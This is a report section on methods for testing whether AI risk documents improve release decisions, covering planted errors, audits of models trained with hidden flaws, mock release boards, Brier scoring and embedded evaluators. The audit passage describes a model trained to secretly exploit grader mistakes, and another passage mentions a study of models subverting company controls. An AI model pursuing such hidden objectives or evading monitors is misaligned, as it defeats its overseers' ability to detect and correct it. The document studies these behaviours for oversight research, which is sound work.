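Many people may sign off a risk document without any of them noticing a serious mistake. To find out how likely this is, a researcher can put known errors into a copy of the document and count how many the reviewers find. The errors might include a wrong figure in a table or a missing survey answer counted as a "no", as happened in Anthropic's staff survey. The reviewers should know they may receive altered documents, and the researcher must make sure nobody uses the altered copy for a real decision.

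Schroter and colleagues sent three papers, each with nine major errors, to 607 reviewers for a medical journal (*What errors do peer reviewers detect, and does training improve their ability to detect them?*, 2008). On average, the reviewers found 2.58 major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third. Some were trained between papers, but the training made little difference.

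If each reviewer of a risk document had a 30 per cent chance of finding any given error, three reviewers working independently would together find about 66 per cent of the errors (1 − 0.7³). The real figure would probably be lower, because some errors are hard for everybody to notice.

Planted errors can also help estimate how many genuine errors remain. If reviewers find 6 of 10 planted errors and 12 genuine ones, they have probably found about 60 per cent of the genuine errors too. That implies a total of about 20 genuine errors, with about 8 not yet found.

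This calculation assumes that planted and genuine errors are equally hard to find, which is the design's main weakness. A wrong number is much easier to plant than a false assumption that everyone in the company already believes. A team could become very good at finding wrong numbers and still miss false assumptions its members share.

### Auditing models with hidden flaws

Researchers can also plant the flaw in the model itself. One team trains some models to have a dangerous behavior, leaves others unchanged, and records which are which. A second team investigates the models without seeing that record and writes a risk analysis of each. This is the most direct way to measure diagnostic value, because the researchers know which warnings are correct.

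Suppose the writers examine 20 flawed models and 20 clean ones, and warn about 14 of the flawed models and 2 of the clean ones. They have warned about 70 per cent of the flawed models and 10 per cent of the clean ones, so the diagnostic value, which is the ratio of these rates, is 7. If an executive starts with a 5 per cent estimate that a model is flawed, a warning should raise it to about 27 per cent and a favourable document should lower it to about 1.7 per cent. These figures are rough because, with only 20 clean models, the true false-alarm rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 1 to 32 per cent.

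*Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (Marks et al., 2025) describes an audit of this kind by researchers at Anthropic and elsewhere. They trained a model with the hidden aim of getting high scores from the systems that grade its answers during training, even where those systems were mistaken. Four teams then looked for the problem without knowing what it was. Three found it, and the fourth had no access to the model's weights or training data. This suggests that access matters a great deal, although with only four teams, some of the difference could be due to skill or luck. All the teams studied the same flawed model, so the experiment can't provide a false-alarm rate.

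The main weakness is that a habit researchers deliberately trained into a model may be easier to detect than one that developed by accident, so writers who score well might still miss a real problem. A bad score is more informative, because writers who miss a fairly simple planted flaw should not be confident about finding subtler ones.

### Mock release boards

Finding a flaw is useful only if the people deciding on release respond to it sensibly. To study this, researchers could form boards of three experienced people and ask each board to choose between release, restricted release and withholding. Half the boards, chosen at random, would receive a full risk document, and the rest would receive the same test results without the document. The cases could be the models with hidden flaws, since the researchers would know which ones were dangerous.

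The study measures the share of boards that choose correctly. If the document raises this from 50 to 70 per cent, the study needs about 90 boards in each group for an 80 per cent chance of detecting the improvement. That is 180 boards, or 540 people. Detecting a rise to only 60 per cent would take about 385 boards per group. The college-admissions experiments were much too small to detect effects of this size reliably.

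About half of the cases should involve models that are acceptable to release. If every model were dangerous, a board could get a perfect score by withholding every model, and the researchers might mistake its timidity for good judgement. They could also give some boards a 20-page document and others a 200-page version with no extra evidence. If the boards with the longer version were more confident but no more accurate, the extra length would be harmful.

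Mock boards have less at stake than real ones, because their members don't lose bonuses for delaying a launch and nobody dies if they approve a bad one. The correct choice may also be unclear, because two boards can agree on the danger and disagree about how much risk is worth taking. Researchers could tell every board how much each outcome is worth, but the study would then test the boards' reasoning and not their choice of values.

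### Scoring the probabilities

The last design checks forecasts against events. Decision-makers or writers give probabilities for events that will soon either happen or not, and the researcher later calculates their Brier score. This is the average of (p − o)² across all forecasts, where p is the probability given and o is 1 if the event happens and 0 if it doesn't. Zero is perfect, 1 is the worst possible, and someone who always answers 50 per cent gets 0.25.

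Here are four invented forecasts about a new model:

| Forecast | Probability | Did it happen? | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red-teamers break the filter within a week | 80% | Yes | (0.8 − 1)² = 0.04 |
| The monitor misses over 10% of test attacks in its first month | 30% | Yes | (0.3 − 1)² = 0.49 |
| An outside reviewer finds a significant error in the risk document | 60% | No | (0.6 − 0)² = 0.36 |
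| The company suspends a feature within 90 days | 10% | No | (0.1 − 0)² = 0.01 |

The average is 0.90/4, or 0.225, slightly better than the score for answering 50 per cent every time. More than half of the total comes from the forecast about the monitor. Four forecasts are far too few to judge anyone by, but a developer could collect hundreds in a year.

Forecasters also get the best expected Brier score by reporting the probability they believe. Someone who believes an event has a 30 per cent chance and reports a probability of q has an expected score of 0.3(1 − q)² + 0.7q², which is lowest, and therefore best, when q is 0.3.

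*Psychological Strategies for Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) describes a tournament in which researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions and measured their accuracy with Brier scores. Training in probability and working in teams both improved accuracy. Forecasts about filters and monitors get feedback at least as quickly as forecasts about world politics, so similar training might help with those forecasts too.

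The main flaw is that the score is almost useless for very rare events. If one executive puts the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent, another puts it at 0.1 per cent, and nothing happens, they score 0.0001 and 0.000001. The first estimate is ten times higher, but the scores differ by only about 0.0001. Forecasters can also choose easy questions, so somebody else should write the questions.

### Testing whether deciders understand the argument

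An executive can approve a risk document without understanding it. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) argues that this is becoming more likely. A good safety case used to be evidence that its writers understood the system, but developers now work under great time pressure, and AI can produce a fluent argument that nobody has thought through.

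A proposal from August 2026 would have the decision-maker write a "Personal Understanding Statement". Its main claim is that they understand enough to make a particular decision based on a particular analysis. The statement covers the safety argument, the system and its surroundings, the decision, and why the company is considering this decision rather than another. The last item matters because an executive could understand everything about public release and never ask whether staff should be using the model.

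For each of these subjects, the decider has to demonstrate five abilities:

- Reason: trace how the main claims follow from the evidence.
- Explain: describe the argument in their own words.
- Predict: say how the conclusion would change if, for example, a piece of evidence became weaker.
- Challenge: find plausible objections.
- Revise: say how the argument would have to change to support the decision.

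Barrett and colleagues also suggest tests that make passive approval harder. The decider might retell a formal argument as a plain story or defend it without help from AI. The decider might also have to respond to a plausible AI-written analysis that contains a logical flaw. This last test resembles the planted-error design, except that it tests the person who will make the decision.

Chief executives aren't expected to understand every technical detail, so in the statement the decision-maker may rely on someone else's understanding if they explain why that person deserves trust. They also list what they don't understand and whether the decision depends on it. For example, they may need to know a test's result but not how the test works internally. But if the decision depends on an assumption they don't understand, they should learn about it, justify relying on someone who does, or postpone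 the decision.

Four people tried the method over 12 weeks, with support from two others, including its developer. They imagined a robotics company that wanted to use an AI coding agent, and they started from DeepMind's safety case for Gemini 2.5 Pro. They could not justify the original plan, so they limited it to the product development team and added controls. Eventually, they decided to invest in more controls and evidence instead of deploying the agent. Preparing the statements also made team members admit that they did not fully understand an analysis they had helped to write.

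This is encouraging, but it was a role-play with no comparison group, and the team devised the understanding tests without taking them. It is also unclear whether better understanding would lead to better choices. The users of the admissions software and the trained intelligence analysts both seemed to understand their problems better, but neither group gave better answers overall. Researchers could help test this link with mock boards by having a random half take the understanding tests before choosing.

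Barrett and colleagues suspect that the ability to predict will be especially important, and it is also fairly easy to score. An examiner could ask an executive whether the argument would still support release if the monitor caught 60 per cent of attacks instead of 90, then compare her answer with the analysts' calculation. Barrett and colleagues leave open the harder problem of how to handle a chain of trust in which the chief executive relies on the technology chief, who relies on the head of research, who relies on the safety engineers.

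### Who could supply the records

Researchers can run mock boards without a developer's help, but they need access to a company to study its real decisions. Embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside a developer for a time, are one possible source of evidence about those decisions. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) describes the company's aim as closing the gap between what evaluators understand about its systems and what the company itself understands.

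METR's arrangement gives the widest access of any announced so far. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have offices and hardware at Anthropic and roughly the same access as the company's own risk assessment teams. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and practices. It can require narrowly defined redactions, but METR can question them in public. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing the chemical and biological chapter of the August risk report, has less access and needs approval to publish.

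In November, OpenAI announced pilots with four organisations. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six that will spend four months studying whether models try to subvert the company's controls. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project with access to safety case documentation, the kind of written analysis this report examines. Transluce will also report which requests for access OpenAI declined.

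Sydney Von Arx, founder of the research group Nightingale, told reporters that only two of the four organisations in these pilots seemed to be allowed to talk to OpenAI's employees and that none could read its internal messages. Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports both her comments and OpenAI's reply that assessors can ask to speak to more staff and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. Without interviews or messages, an evaluator studying release decisions would struggle to learn what executives thought before they read a risk analysis.

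Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. A model that OpenAI withholds may stay in internal use, so the public could learn least about the cases where outcomes are already missing. But the board committee that oversees safety at OpenAI will receive the full findings.

Evaluators who arrive early are more likely to see how a decision developed. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that the problem behind the Hugging Face break-in arose long before the model was finished, so tests of the finished model could not have caught it. Similarly, an evaluator who arrives in the week of a launch is too late to ask the decision-makers for their first estimates.

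Evaluators who have long access to a company's internal data can reach findings that outsiders could not. NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* reports that METR spent about 11 weeks with Anthropic's data and estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as a year earlier. But Anthropic's redactions limited how much detail METR could give about the estimate.

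Voluntary access can also bias the results. In its pilot assessment of four companies, METR let any participant withdraw without public notice before approving the release of its private information. METR also acknowledges that it sometimes held back unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant. These terms may have been reasonable for a first attempt, but they could distort a study of whether risk analyses work. If ten companies joined and the four whose documents changed nothing then left, readers would see six successes out of six. Researchers should therefore publish the list of participants at the start.

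In the annual audits that Illinois will require, auditors could check that decision-makers recorded their estimates before they read the risk analysis. Auditors can confirm the date of an estimate without judging whether it was right.

A regulator is probably best placed to combine the records, because it could require every developer to use the same form and no developer could withdraw unnoticed. But executives may be reluctant to write down a 5 per cent chance of disaster if a court might read it later. The concern is realistic, since California has sued OpenAI over incidents including the Hugging Face break-in, as ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports. The regulator could keep individual estimates confidential and publish only the totals, although lawmakers would have to decide whether courts could still demand the originals.

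### A one-page decision record

A developer could keep a short record of each release decision without waiting for a regulator, filling in the first half before anyone sees the risk document. The example below uses an invented model, Larch 2, and three invented deciders, A, B and C.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| **Completed before reading, 2–20 February** | |
| Decision | Whether to sell public access to Larch 2 from 14 March |
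| Plan if nobody writes a document | Public release on 14 March with the existing monitor |
| Harm | Larch 2 materially helps cause an incident with more than 100 deaths within a year |
| Burden of proof | Staff must show that the monitor works before public release |
| Limit, set 2 February before testing | No public release if the monitor misses more than 10 of 100 test attacks |
| First estimates of harm, 20 February | A: 0.1%. B: 0.2%. C: 1% |
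| First choices | A and B: public release. C: vetted customers only |
| Choice if the limit is broken | A: public release anyway. B and C: vetted customers only |
| **Completed after reading, 27 February onwards** | |
| Main finding | The monitor missed 18 of 100 attacks; a second team, using different attacks, counted 16 |
| New estimates and choices | A: 0.2%, public release. B: 0.8%, vetted customers. C: 2%, vetted customers |
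| What the deciders don't understand | Why the monitor fails in some languages. The decision depends on this, so they rely on the head of safeguards, who reproduced the failures |
| Other pressures | A rival launched on 25 February; two large customers asked for an early date |
| Decision, 1 March | Vetted customers only, while engineers repair the monitor |
| Forecasts to score | Monitor misses 10 or fewer of 100 new attacks by 30 April: 70%. A vetted customer reports serious misuse by 31 May: 5% |
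| Reopen the decision if | The monitor passes a new test, the model gains new tools, or anyone reports serious misuse |

This record is much better evidence than a press release that the document affected the decision. B changed her choice after reading about a failure she had earlier said would change it. The company also abandoned its original plan, although the rival's launch and the customers' requests gave it reasons to keep to the date. A's answers are useful too, because they show that he had decided to release the model whatever the test found, so the document would have had no effect if he had been the only decider.

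The record can't prove that vetted access was the right choice, because nobody will know what the public would have done with Larch 2 in March. The deciders might also fill in the first half afterwards and invent suitable estimates. The company could prevent this by sending the first half to an auditor or evaluator on 20 February, a week before the deciders receive the document. The auditor should also keep the records of decisions that stayed the same, because keeping only those that changed would make the documents look more influential than they are.
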